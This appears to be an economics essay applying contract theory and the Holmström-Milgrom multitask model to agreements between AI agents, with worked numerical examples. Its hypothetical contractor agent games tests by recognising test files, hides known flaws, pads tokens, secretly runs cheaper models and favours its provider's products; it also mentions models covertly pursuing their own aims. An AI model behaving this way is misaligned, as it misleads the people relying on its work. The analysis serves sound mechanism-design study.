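# Agreements with partly verifiable terms: does enforcing what can be checked shift defection to what cannot?

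## What an agreement can and cannot verify

Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between people with different interests and different information, distinguishes between verifiable and unverifiable terms. A term is verifiable if the injured party can prove a breach to whoever enforces the agreement, which may be a court, an arbitrator, or a program that holds the payment until certain conditions are met. A term is unverifiable if nobody can prove a breach to the enforcer, even when the other party has noticed it. Most agreements to do work contain both kinds. A building contract sets a completion date, which is easy to check, but the owner also relies on the builder to take care with work that the plaster will hide.

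The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when one person has several duties, a stronger reward for the duty that is easy to measure can draw attention away from the others. A factory worker on piece rates, for instance, may turn out more units at the expense of quality.

The same worry now applies to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that act for someone by running code, buying services or hiring other agents. Engineers have begun to design machine-enforced agreements between these agents, which rely on formal proofs, signed hardware reports and automatic tests. These tools can make some terms very hard to break, but they leave others as easy to break as before. The question is whether agents that can no longer get away with breaking the checkable terms will break the uncheckable ones more often than they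 otherwise would.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists use the word "agent" in an older and wider sense than computer scientists do. In Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984), the agent chooses an action that affects both parties, and the principal decides in advance how the agent's fee will depend on what the principal observes. This is difficult when the principal cannot see the action and the result depends partly on luck. Without luck, the principal could infer the action from the result. A patient cannot check how diligent a physician has been, and a patient who stays ill may have had a careless physician or a disease that is hard to treat. Arrow calls this a hidden-action problem. It is also called moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a householder with a fire policy has less reason to be careful with matches.

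Arrow separates hidden action from hidden information. When information is hidden, the agent knows something the principal does not, so the principal may watch everything the agent does and still be unable to tell whether it was the right choice.

A principal who cannot see effort can still pay for it indirectly if the effort affects a result that both sides can measure. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example. The agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a high effort at a cost of 2. Without effort, the agent produces nothing. Moderate effort is equally likely to produce a result worth 1 or 7 to the principal. High effort produces the result worth 7 five times out of six, and the result worth 1 otherwise.

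Suppose the principal pays 1 for the lesser result and 3 for the better one. Moderate effort then earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after costs. High effort earns about 2.67, or 0.67 after costs. The agent chooses moderate effort, and the principal keeps 2 on average. Now suppose the principal pays 3 for the better result and nothing for the lesser one. Both levels of effort leave the agent with 0.5 after costs, and on the usual assumption that the agent settles a tie in the principal's favour, it chooses high effort. The principal then keeps 3.5 on average. The principal doesn't observe effort in either case, but the second scheme ties pay more closely to the evidence of it.

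The same structure appears when one AI agent delegates to another. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that an AI supervisor is in the position of a principal when it hands subtasks to other agents. A sub-agent works from text that the supervisor has not seen. The supervisor sees only selected parts of the sub-agent's intermediate reasoning, or none of it, and nobody can easily read a decision from the billions of numbers in the sub-agent's model. Rauba and colleagues accept that these gaps are harmless while supervisor and sub-agent have the same aim, but they cite experiments in which language models covertly pursued aims of their own.

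How far those experiments apply to ordinary work is open to dispute, but two companies can have conflicting interests regardless. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which proposes requiring agents to prove that each action respects the agreement before it runs, gives the example of a client who hires another company's agent to do some shopping. The agent may complete the task but favour its provider's products over better ones, and the client may be unable to inspect how it chose. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) considers a contractor that privately decides which language model to run and how many tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers usually bill) to use. The client sees only the quality of the result. If the client pays by the token, the contractor gains by padding its work or by secretly running a cheaper model than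 the client supposes.

### Who can see a breach

Harris and Raviv (1979) remarked that some earlier models assumed either that everyone knew the agent's action with certainty or that only the agent knew anything about it. In an important case between these extremes, both parties know what happened but neither can prove it to the enforcer. Economists call such facts observable but not verifiable. According to the textbook account in CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a fact can go into an enforceable contract only if both parties can observe it and a court can verify it. A contract that leaves out something important for this reason is incomplete.

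Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates incompleteness with a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities, and the parties cannot list in advance the ones that will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. Both sides can see the ash, and a court could have it measured, but that would not help the plant because the contract has no clause about ash.

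Terms therefore go unenforced for different reasons. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists the ones economists usually give: the parties cannot foresee everything, writing down everything they do foresee costs too much, and courts may be unable to understand the terms or check the facts. Tirole is wary of relying on the first reason. Parties who cannot describe an invention in advance can still agree that the inventor will describe it once it exists, and that the buyer will then either take it at a fixed price or refuse it and pay nothing. This can work as well as a full description in advance, but only if they can commit not to renegotiate. Otherwise the buyer can refuse a good invention and bargain the price down.

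Whether a term is verifiable also depends on who or what enforces the agreement. A judge can listen to an expert witness explain why a piece of software is badly written, while a program that releases a payment when ten tests pass checks only whether they pass. Moving a dispute from a court to a program may make enforcement faster and cheaper, but it may also make some terms unverifiable that a court could have verified.

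### A contract for a data-processing program

In the example used throughout, a client's AI agent hires a contractor's AI agent to write a program that merges each day's sales records from many shops into one clean table. In economists' terms, the client's AI agent (from here on, "the client") is the principal and the contractor's AI agent ("the contractor") is the agent. The client places the fee in escrow, where a neutral program holds the money and pays it out only if the contractor has kept the terms the program can check.

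| Term | What a breach looks like | Who can see the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The program arrives a day late | Both parties and the enforcer |
| Spending cap | The computing bill passes the agreed limit | Both parties and the enforcer |
| Tests passed | The program fails one of the agreed tests | Both parties and the enforcer |
| Identity of the model | The contractor runs a cheaper model than agreed | Both parties and the enforcer, given a signed hardware report |
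| Ease of later maintenance | The code works, but a small change to it takes days | Both parties, once the client tries to change it |
| Care over cases the tests miss | Sales with a missing date silently vanish from the table | The contractor, and the client if it stumbles on such a sale |
| Candour about known weaknesses | The handover note omits a flaw that the contractor found | The contractor alone |
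| Not favouring its own products | The program relies on the contractor's paid database where a free one would serve better | Everyone sees the choice; only the contractor has the reasons for it |

The fourth row differs from the setting in Sreenivas and Larson, where the client cannot learn which model did the work. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware about which software it is running, can make the choice of model a verifiable term. It does not show whether the model used its capacity well.

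The last row is a case of Arrow's hidden information. The client can see in the code which database the contractor chose, but to show that the choice was disloyal, the client would have to know which alternatives the contractor considered and what the contractor found out about them.

Some of these entries change with time. A sale with a missing date may turn up in March, after the escrow program paid out in January. The client then has evidence of a flaw but not of carelessness, since careful programmers also miss things. The client could have made that case verifiable by asking for a test with a missing date, but it could not have asked for tests of cases it had not thought of. It wanted a program that handles its records correctly but could only specify one that passes a list of tests, and the contractor's care matters most for the records those tests don't cover.

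The escrow program pays out even if the code is tangled or has a flaw that only the contractor has noticed, so both defects count as unverifiable here. A client who sees that the code is tangled can decline to rehire the contractor, but it cannot punish a flaw it never discovers.

### Diversion and residual defection

To defect on a term is to do less than both parties understood the agreement to require. Suppose that the client used to pay on delivery and now uses the escrow program, so the contractor earns nothing for work that is late or fails the tests. The client then finds that the contractor still often neglects the cases that the tests miss. One possible explanation is that the contractor always neglected them and the escrow program did not change this. This is residual defection, meaning defection on unverifiable terms that existed before enforcement and continues after it. Another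 is that the contractor moved time and tokens from those cases to meeting the deadline and passing the tests. This is diversion, a rise in defection on unverifiable terms caused by stronger enforcement of the verifiable ones.

The figures in the next table are invented. For each kind of term, they give the share of contracts in which the contractor breaks at least one such term, before and after the client starts to enforce the verifiable terms.

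| Invented case | Verifiable terms, before | Verifiable terms, after | Unverifiable terms, before | Unverifiable terms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual defection only | 30% | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Residual defection and diversion | 30% | 2% | 25% | 40% |
| Enforcement improves both | 30% | 2% | 55% | 40% |

After enforcement begins, a client that knows only its current contracts sees the same result in all three cases, with almost perfect compliance on the terms that the escrow program checks and a 40% defection rate on the rest. In the top row, enforcement had no effect on that 40%. In the middle row, 25 points of it are residual and enforcement added the other 15. In the bottom row, enforcement lowered the rate to 40%, which might happen if code tidy enough to pass the tests is also easier to maintain.

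The difference affects whether the client should want enforcement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a contract with a breach of the verifiable terms costs the client 100 and one with a breach of the unverifiable terms costs it 300. The expected loss per contract after enforcement is 2 + 120 = 122 in every row. Before enforcement it was 150 in the top row, so the escrow program saves the client 28 per contract, though breaches of the unverifiable terms still need some other remedy. In the middle row it was only 105, so enforcement leaves the client worse off by 17 per contract, even though its records show lateness and failed tests falling from 30% to 2%.

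A contractor can divert effort from unenforced work, such as handling untested cases, only if it was already doing some of that work. Economists do not assume that people's unenforced effort is zero. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), allows for workers who prefer doing some work to none and so put in some effort without incentive pay. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents make a comparable effort without incentives. The amount of that effort limits how much they can divert.

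The percentage of breaches that involve unverifiable terms can suggest a shift in defection where there has been none. In the top row, counting at most one breach of each kind per contract, unverifiable terms account for 40 of every 70 breaches before enforcement (57%) and 40 of every 42 afterwards (95%). The percentage rises because the contractor breaches the verifiable terms less often, while it treats the unverifiable ones exactly as it did before.

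Distinguishing diversion from residual defection requires comparing defection on unverifiable terms with and without enforcement, in contracts that are otherwise alike. If the client adopts the escrow program in the same month that the contractor adopts a new model, a before-and-after comparison mixes their effects. Strict terms may also change who applies for the work, so the client would be comparing different contractors. Assigning similar jobs at random to enforced and unenforced contracts, with the same contractors and the same fee on offer, avoids both problems.

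The researcher also needs a way to see what the enforcer cannot. They might hold back a second set of tests, plant a flaw and see whether the contractor reports it, or pay a programmer to read the code months later. The contractor must not expect the results of these checks to affect its pay. Otherwise the hidden terms would become enforceable, and the experiment would no longer measure how the contractor treats terms that nobody can enforce.

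## The Holmström-Milgrom model, step by step

In Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model, the effect of stronger enforcement on the unverifiable terms depends mainly on the agent's costs, especially on whether work on the rewarded task makes the unrewarded task harder or easier. In the contract for the sales-data program, for example, task 1 is the work of passing the agreed tests, which the client can measure, and task 2 is care over the records that the tests miss, which the client cannot measure.

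### Effort, cost, signals and pay

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks, written as the effort vector t = (t₁, t₂). Effort can be anything costly that the agent divides between tasks, such as hours, tokens or computing time. It brings the principal a benefit B(t) and costs the agent C(t), both measured in money. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that C is convex, which means that extra effort costs more the more the agent is already doing.

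The principal sees effort t only through a signal x, which is effort plus random error. If only task 1 affects the signal, then x = t₁ + ε, where the error ε has mean zero and variance σ². In the sales-data contract, such error might arise because a slow server sometimes makes a test fail. The benefit B need not show up in any signal.

Pay is a straight-line function of the signal:

w = a·x + F

The rate a, or incentive strength, is the amount by which the agent's pay changes when measured performance changes by one unit. If a = 0, the agent earns only the fixed fee F.

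Real contracts often use thresholds instead, such as a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Holmström describes a salesperson who pushes sales into the next month to get a head start, either because she has already met the target or because the month is nearly over and the target is out of reach. A straight-line scheme pays the same for every sale, so she gains nothing from shifting the dates. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under fairly special assumptions, a straight-line scheme is the best way to pay an agent who watches results accumulate and can adjust effort at every moment. An escrow program that releases the whole fee if every test passes, and nothing otherwise, is a threshold scheme, so the model fits it only roughly.

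The last ingredient is the agent's dislike of risk, which the coefficient r measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the agent the utility function −e^(−rw). With normally distributed errors, an uncertain payment is then worth its average minus ½r times its variance. If r is 0.01, a payment that averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20 is worth 98. Since the contract multiplies the error in x by a, the variance of pay is a²σ² and the agent's cost of bearing it is ½ra²σ². This gives the two sides the following payoffs:

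Agent: a·t₁ + F − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ra²σ²

Principal: B(t₁, t₂) − a·t₁ − F

In the sum of the two, the payments cancel:

Joint surplus: B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ra²σ²

The fee F moves money between the parties without changing the total, so they can choose the rate that maximizes the total and then bargain over F. They cannot choose t directly; the agent chooses it after seeing the rate.

### How the agent responds to the rate

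Write C₁ for the cost of a little more effort on task 1, and C₂ for the same on task 2. The agent adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns. If the client paid for both tasks, this would give aᵢ = Cᵢ(t) for each task i. With pay for task 1 only, the conditions are

C₁ = a and C₂ = 0.

The condition C₂ = 0 can hold at a positive amount of effort only if the agent prefers doing a little of task 2 to doing none, and a great deal depends on whether the agent has this preference. If every minute of work were a burden, C₂ would be above zero from the start and the agent would do none of task 2.

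Now let the client raise the rate by a small amount da. Both conditions must go on holding, so the two efforts change by amounts dt₁ and dt₂ that satisfy

C₁₁·dt₁ + C₁₂·dt₂ = da

C₁₂·dt₁ + C₂₂·dt₂ = 0.

C₁₁ is how fast the marginal cost of task 1 rises as the agent does more of task 1, and C₂₂ is the same for task 2. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of one task adds to the marginal cost of the other. The bottom line rearranges to

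dt₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂)·dt₁.

For each unit of effort that task 1 gains, task 2 loses C₁₂/C₂₂ units. Diversion in this model is exactly this ratio. When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are effort substitutes, so rewarding one reduces effort on the other. A contractor with a fixed token budget is in this position, because tokens it spends on the tests are not available for anything else. When C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are effort complements, so rewarding one raises effort on both. For example, a contractor that has to study the sales records closely to pass the tests may also find the odd cases. When C₁₂ is zero, effort on task 2 does not change.

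The contractor's choices do not depend on how the tasks combine to benefit the client. Even if the program is useless to the client unless it both passes the tests and copes with strange records, the contractor earns nothing from B and divides its effort according to its own costs.

### The best rate

The client wants the rate at which a small further increase adds nothing to the joint surplus. Raising a changes the surplus through both efforts and through the cost of risk:

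(B₁ − C₁)·dt₁/da + (B₂ − C₂)·dt₂/da − raσ² = 0

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the client of a little more effort on each task. Putting in C₁ = a, C₂ = 0 and the responses just derived gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate:

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The top line is the true value of a unit of effort on task 1. This is its direct value, B₁, minus the value of the task 2 effort it displaces, which is B₂ times the exchange ratio C₁₂/C₂₂. If the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative, so the subtraction becomes an addition and the client should pay more for task 1 than it is worth by itself.

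The denominator is the discount for risk, which grows with the agent's risk aversion r and with the noise σ². The bracket at the end determines how strongly task 1 effort responds to pay. Because dt₁/da is 1 divided by that bracket, a smaller bracket means a stronger response. When a rise in the rate produces more effort, the client has more reason to accept the cost of risk. If the tasks do not interact, C₁₂ is zero and the formula reduces to B₁ / (1 + rσ²C₁₁), the usual result for a job with a single task.

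The top line can be negative, which would mean charging the contractor for each test it passes. The contractor could then gain by breaking its own program. Where an agent can lower its score without effort, zero is the lowest rate worth considering, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that zero can be the best rate even when the measure of task 1 is perfectly accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose that the contractor does not mind risk (r = 0), that the client values task 2 twice as highly as task 1, and that the functions are

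B = t₁ + 2t₂

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + s·t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂.

The number s sets how the tasks interact, since C₁₂ = s. Because of the terms −t₁ − t₂, the contractor would do the first stretch of work on each task without pay. Both C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1, so the best rate is 1 − 2s.

When s = 0.5, the contractor's two conditions are t₁ + ½t₂ − 1 = a and t₂ + ½t₁ − 1 = 0, which solve to t₁ = (0.5 + a)/0.75 and t₂ = (0.5 − 0.5a)/0.75. With a fixed fee (a = 0), the contractor puts 0.67 into each task. The client's benefit is 2, the contractor's cost is −0.67 (the contractor is better off working this much than idling), and the joint surplus is 2.67. At a rate of 1 (a = 1), the contractor puts 2 into the tests and nothing into the other records. The benefit is still 2, but the cost rises to 0, so the surplus falls to 2.

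Each cell in the table gives the efforts (t₁, t₂) and then the joint surplus. Changing s also changes the cost of the whole job, so surpluses can be compared only within a row.

| Interaction between the tasks | Rate 0 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5, substitutes | (0.67, 0.67), 2.67 | (1.33, 0.33), 2.50 | (2.00, 0.00), 2.00 | 0 |
| s = 0.25, weaker substitutes | (0.80, 0.80), 3.20 | (1.33, 0.67), 3.33 | (1.87, 0.53), 3.20 | 0.5 |
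| s = 0, independent | (1.00, 1.00), 4.00 | (1.50, 1.00), 4.38 | (2.00, 1.00), 4.50 | 1 |
| s = −0.5, complements | (2.00, 2.00), 8.00 | (2.67, 2.33), 9.17 | (3.33, 2.67), 10.00 | 2 |

With s = 0, there is no diversion, and the client should pay the full value of task 1. With s = −0.5, paying for the tests raises the neglected task from 2 to 2.67, and the client should raise the rate above 1.

In the row for s = 0.25, a rate of 0.5 causes diversion, reducing effort on the untested records from 0.80 to 0.67. The client is still better off, because the gain on the tests outweighs the loss. So finding diversion is not enough to show that enforcement was a mistake. But a client that forgot about task 2 would set the rate at 1, which would cancel the whole gain.

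The example also separates diversion from residual defection. With s = 0.5, the joint surplus is highest, at 4.67, when effort is 0.67 on the tests and 2.67 on the untested records. If both parties understood the agreement to require those amounts, a contractor on a fixed fee falls 2 units short on the records, and one paid a rate of 1 on the tests falls 2.67 short. Diversion accounts for 0.67 of that second shortfall. The other 2 units are residual defection, which no rate on the tests between 0 and 1 would reduce.

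### Proposition 1: the home contractor

The best rate was exactly zero at s = 0.5 only because of the numbers used in this example. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 shows that the best rate is zero for all benefit and cost functions that meet certain conditions.

They start from a puzzle about building work. Contracts for remodelling a home rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the owner, and although such clauses are easy to write and quite usual in commercial construction. Let t₁ be attention to finishing on time, which the owner can measure, perhaps with some error. Let t₂ be attention to things the owner cannot measure, such as courtesy, detail and helpful advice. (Holmstrom and Milgrom number them the other way round.) The proposition rests on these assumptions:

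- The builder's cost depends only on total attention, T = t₁ + t₂, so an hour costs the same whichever task it goes to. The tasks are perfect substitutes.
- The builder is happy to work up to some total T̄ without extra pay. In symbols, C′(T) ≤ 0 up to T̄, and C′(T̄) = 0.
- The benefit B rises with both kinds of attention, but B(t₁, 0) = 0. A job done with no care at all is worth nothing, however punctual.

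Under these conditions the best straight-line contract has a = 0. The proof compares the possible signs of a.

Suppose a = 0, so the builder receives a fixed fee, which carries no risk. The builder works T̄ in total. C is the same for every split of T̄, so the builder is willing to use the split the owner prefers. The joint surplus is the largest value of B that any split of T̄ can produce, minus C(T̄). That value of B is above zero.

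Suppose a > 0. An hour on punctuality has the same cost to the builder as an hour on care, but only punctuality now earns anything, so the builder puts everything into it and B = 0. The surplus is then −C(T) − ½ra²σ², where T is the total hours the builder chooses. This cannot exceed −C(T̄), because T̄ is the total at which cost is lowest, and −C(T̄) is less than the surplus under the fixed fee.

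If a < 0, the builder drops punctuality and gives at most T̄ to care. The owner could get the same outcome, or a better split, by paying a fixed fee, which carries no cost of risk.

So a = 0 is best, and since no step used r, the result holds for a builder who is indifferent to risk.

Suppose C = ½T² − T, so that T̄ = 1, and B = 4√(t₁t₂). With a fixed fee, the builder gives half a unit of effort to each task, B is 2, and the surplus is 2.5. If the owner offers a rate of 0.1 for punctuality, the builder works 1.1 units. Because C depends only on total effort, even a tiny reward for one task leads the builder to put all of them into it. The surplus falls to about 0.5.

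Real tasks are seldom such perfect substitutes, and a house finished without much courtesy still has some value. The proof also assumes that the builder follows the owner's wishes whenever it has no reason to do otherwise. The proposition compares only linear payment schemes, so it doesn't cover a clause that pays for finishing by the first of June and nothing more for finishing in May.

The proposition would explain the missing clauses, and it fits the contrast with commercial construction, where the work is more standard and buyers can specify and check quality. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void the deadline. The absence of the clauses is not enough to show which explanation is right. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and that firms that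 use them tend to inspect quality carefully, which fits the model better.

### The effort an agent makes without pay

Everything so far depends on the assumption that the agent does some unpaid work willingly. Holmström writes this as C′(0) < 0, meaning that the first bit of effort has a negative cost.

In a job with one task, this assumption hardly matters. The best rate for a risk-neutral agent is B₁ whether or not it would do a little work unpaid, so earlier models could safely assume that unpaid agents do nothing. With two tasks, the assumption can reverse the advice. To see this, we can delete the terms −t₁ − t₂ from the worked example with s = 0.5 and leave everything else unchanged, so that all work is a burden from the start.

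| | Rate 0 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some willing effort | (0.67, 0.67), 2.67 | (1.33, 0.33), 2.50 | (2.00, 0.00), 2.00 | 0 |
| No willing effort | (0.00, 0.00), 0.00 | (0.50, 0.00), 0.38 | (1.00, 0.00), 0.50 | 1 |

The tasks are as much substitutes as before, but the unwilling contractor would not have looked at the untested records anyway, so the client loses nothing by paying for the tests and should pay their full value. All of this contractor's neglect is residual defection. The warning against strong incentives therefore applies to agents with some goodwill that those incentives could reduce. A client that believes its contractor will skip any work it can get away with skipping should enforce every term it can.

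If the tasks are complements instead, enforcing one also increases unpaid effort on the other. With s at −0.5 and no willing effort from the contractor, a rate of 1 draws 1.33 units into the tests and 0.67 into the other records, whereas a fixed fee would have produced nothing in either.

The Holmström-Milgrom model does not specify where willing effort comes from. The source could be pride, habit or, in a language model, dispositions acquired in training. The result depends on how much of that effort goes to the task the client cannot measure.

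### When the measure tracks the wrong thing

In the examples so far, the test score was an honest, if noisy, record of effort on task 1. A separate problem arises when the agent can raise the score by doing something worthless. The economist George Baker analysed it in papers of 1992 and 2002, and the accounting scholars Feltham and Xie gave it a form in 1994 that much later work has used. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a version for an agent who does not mind risk, in which both the benefit and the measure are weighted sums of two actions:

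B = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂

x = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂

The cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂², so the actions do not compete for the agent's attention and willing effort plays no part.

Suppose the contractor can raise its test score by making the program handle sales records correctly (t₁), or by writing code that recognises the test files and returns the expected answers (t₂). Both actions raise the score equally, but only the first benefits the client, so the score is x = t₁ + t₂ and the client's benefit is B = t₁. The contractor increases each action until its marginal cost equals the pay rate a, so t₁ = t₂ = a, and the joint surplus is a − a². At a rate of 1, which would be best if the score could not be faked, the contractor does one unit of real work and one unit of faking, and the surplus is zero. The best rate is 0.5, which gives a surplus of 0.25. If the client could pay for real work directly, the surplus would be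 0.5.

For any weights, the best rate is

a = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²).

Gibbons splits this into scale and alignment. Scale is the length of the vector f divided by the length of g, and it corrects for a score that changes a lot when the benefit changes a little. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between f and g. It is 1 when the score weights the actions in the same proportions as the client values them, and 0 when raising the score doesn't benefit the client. In the example the cosine is about 0.71.

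A performance measure should be judged by what people do once their pay depends on it, and its past correlation with results may be a poor guide to that. Gibbons reports Baker's argument against relying on such correlations. A firm's yearly earnings and its share price may rise and fall together because the same business cycle affects both, yet a manager who earns a bonus on yearly earnings neglects everything whose benefits come later.

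Baker's 1992 model produces the same problem with only one kind of action. The agent learns something about the circumstances before acting, and the measure doesn't reflect those circumstances. For example, if a test suite gives one point for every bug fixed, but one bug would cost the client a thousand times as much as another and only the contractor knows which, the contractor will fix the easy ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that this case fits their own model if one treats the same action in different circumstances as different tasks.

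Holmström cites Wells Fargo as a real case of people raising a score without creating value. The bank gave branch managers bonuses for selling more products to existing customers, and it tightened the targets over the years. Some managers began opening accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts counted towards the targets and brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank incurred $185 million in penalties and its reputation was ruined.

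This kind of gaming differs from the diversion in the 1991 model in two ways that matter for machine-enforced agreements. First, real work in the example rises with the rate, from nothing to a full unit, so the contractor is not neglecting task 1 in order to cheat. Second, the contractor needs no initial goodwill, because an agent that does nothing without pay has no care to divert but can still start faking test results once they are worth money. If both parties understood that the contractor would not tailor its code to the tests, the fakery breaches an unverifiable term, and enforcement caused the breach.

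A measure that only leaves something out is a milder case. If B = t₁ + t₂ and x = t₁, the formula gives a rate of 1, and the agent does one full unit of the measured action and none of the other. The client loses a good deal from the omission, but the incentive did not cause it, because the agent would have done none of the other action under a fixed fee either.

### What depends on risk aversion

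In a job with one task, risk aversion is the only reason in this model to pay less than the full value of performance. If r is zero, the best rate is B₁. Many of the multitask results hold without risk aversion. The worked example, Proposition 1 and the faked tests all had a risk-neutral agent.

Adding risk lowers the best rate where it was positive. With rσ² = 1 in the worked example, it falls from 1 to 0.5 when the tasks are independent, and from 2 to about 1.14 when they are complements with s = −0.5. It stays at zero when they are substitutes with s = 0.5.

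Gaming and risk can have the same effect on the best rate. If B = t₁ and x = t₁ + g₂t₂, Gibbons's formula gives a = 1/(1 + g₂²). The one-task formula with noise and the same cost of effort gives a = 1/(1 + rσ²). The best rate is therefore the same for a measure that the agent can game with g₂ = 1 as for a noisy measure that the agent can't game with rσ² = 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that, in general, wasteful manipulation can replace random error and yield the same incentives. Weak incentives in a contract are thus poor evidence that the agent is risk-averse.

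Some conclusions do depend on risk aversion. One concerns a task that the client can measure, but only badly. In Holmström's example, a firm counts a seller's sales exactly but can only guess from customer feedback how the seller affects its reputation. If the seller were indifferent to risk, the firm could pay full value for both, since errors in the feedback would average out. A seller who dislikes risk would demand compensation for a large bonus based on unreliable feedback, so the firm cuts that bonus. It then has to cut the reward for sales too, or the seller will neglect reputation. A small cut from full pay for sales costs the firm almost nothing in lost sales and brings a real gain in reputation. The firm can therefore motivate a task either by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. Holmström and Milgrom also apply this idea to job design, ownership and limits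 on outside activities.

In the sales-data contract, an occasional spot check of the untested records could therefore achieve much of what a full measurement would, provided that it is right on average, the escrow program can act on it and the contractor can tolerate some random variation in pay. A company whose agents take on thousands of small jobs can tolerate this more easily than a single worker who has rent to pay. In the worked example with s = 0.5, a risk-neutral contractor paid at a rate of 1 for the tests and 2 for an unbiased measure of the rest would choose the ideal efforts and produce the full surplus of 4.67.

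Another result that depends on risk aversion is that it may be better to offer no incentive for tasks of small value. If even the first unit of effort on a task is unpleasant, so that C′(0) is above zero, the client must offer a rate of at least C′(0) to get any effort. The agent then bears a risk that costs at least ½r[C′(0)]²σ².

Risk also complicates the choice between measures. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, proves that a measure that weights the tasks exactly as the principal values them beats every other equally informative measure in general only if all tasks are equally costly and do not interact. His formula for the joint surplus illustrates this. Let two tasks be equally valuable, with costs ½t₁² and 2t₂², let r be 1, and hold the signal-to-noise ratio (the sum of the squared weights divided by the variance of the error) at 1. A measure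 that weights both tasks equally yields a surplus of 0.24, while one that gives the first task two and a half times the weight of the second yields 0.275. Pay tied to the measure exposes the agent to risk, so it makes sense to put more of it on the task where it induces more effort. With r = 0, the equally weighted measure is best.

When the contractor does not mind risk, the problem arises only from limits on what the parties can prove. If they could write the benefit B into the contract, the client could give all of it to the contractor in return for a fixed payment, and the contractor would weigh the untested records exactly as the client does. Holmstrom and Milgrom note, crediting Baker, that this standard remedy fails when B is too poorly observed to contract on, as in the sales-data job, where B depends on records that nobody has thought to test.

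## Hard constraints and repeated dealings between two parties

In the 1991 model, an employer pays a rate for each unit of measured performance, and only the worker can defect. Agreements between AI agents often differ in both ways. The checked terms may carry no rate. Instead, the escrow program may withhold the fee if the delivered code fails its tests, or a gate may block a forbidden action before it happens, as in the proof-carrying contracts that Ciliberto and colleagues propose. The client can also defect, for example by promising a bonus for careful work and then denying that the work was careful.

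Hard limits divert effort much as pay does, though sometimes far less. Repeated dealing matters more, because when the parties deal repeatedly, enforcing the verifiable terms can increase defection on the unverifiable ones even if the agent's tasks do not compete with each other.

### Minimums

A minimum sets how much of a task the contractor must do and pays nothing for doing more. In the earlier worked example with s = 0.5, a contractor on a fixed fee puts 0.67 into passing the tests (t₁) and 0.67 into care over the untested records (t₂). Suppose the escrow program now accepts nothing below t₁ = 1.33. The contractor meets the minimum exactly, and then adds care until a little more of it would be a burden:

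C₂ = t₂ + ½·1.33 − 1 = 0, so t₂ = 0.33.

A pay rate of 0.5 produced the same two efforts as the minimum, because at t₁ = 1.33 the last unit of work on the tests costs the contractor 0.5. The joint surplus falls from 2.67 to 2.50 in both cases. Under the minimum, though, the contractor receives nothing for the extra work, so it will require a fee at least 0.17 higher to accept the job.

A minimum of 0.5 would change nothing, because the contractor already does more than that. Even a small pay rate would have an effect. If the tasks are complements (s = −0.5), forcing work on the tests up from 2 to 2.67 raises care from 2 to 2.33.

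In the home contractor example, requiring a minimum level of punctuality does much less harm than paying for punctuality. A rate of 0.1 for punctuality cut the surplus from 2.5 to about 0.5. If the owner instead requires at least 0.6 units of punctuality, the builder still willingly works one unit in total, so 0.4 is left for care and the surplus is 2.46. The minimum does less harm because it stops drawing effort to punctuality once the builder has met it, whereas pay keeps drawing effort however much the builder has already done.

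The owner still has to choose a sensible minimum. A minimum of 0.9 would reduce the surplus to 1.7, and a minimum of 1 would use up all the willing effort, leaving a house that is finished on time but worthless. Noise makes this worse, because if a good program sometimes fails a test when the server is slow, a contractor that risks losing its whole fee will aim well above the official minimum.

### Prohibitions

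Suppose the contractor can cheat by running a cheaper model than it agreed to (x₁) or by skimping on checking its own work (x₂). Attestation then makes x₁ impossible. Whether x₂ rises depends on why the contractor was cheating.

Take a contractor that bid too low and wants to recover the money somewhere. Its payoff from cheating is

x₁ + x₂ − ½(x₁ + x₂)².

The squared term represents the risk of trouble, which rises as total cheating grows. The contractor gains from a little more cheating until the total reaches 1, and it is indifferent to how that total is split between x₁ and x₂. If it used to split the total evenly, blocking x₁ raises x₂ from 0.5 to 1, so the client eliminates one form of cheating without reducing the total.

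Now give each form of cheating its own risk, so that the payoff is

x₁ + x₂ − ½x₁² − ½x₂².

The contractor chooses x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Blocking x₁ cuts the total from 2 to 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The contractor judged each opportunity separately, so losing one gives it no new reason to take the other.

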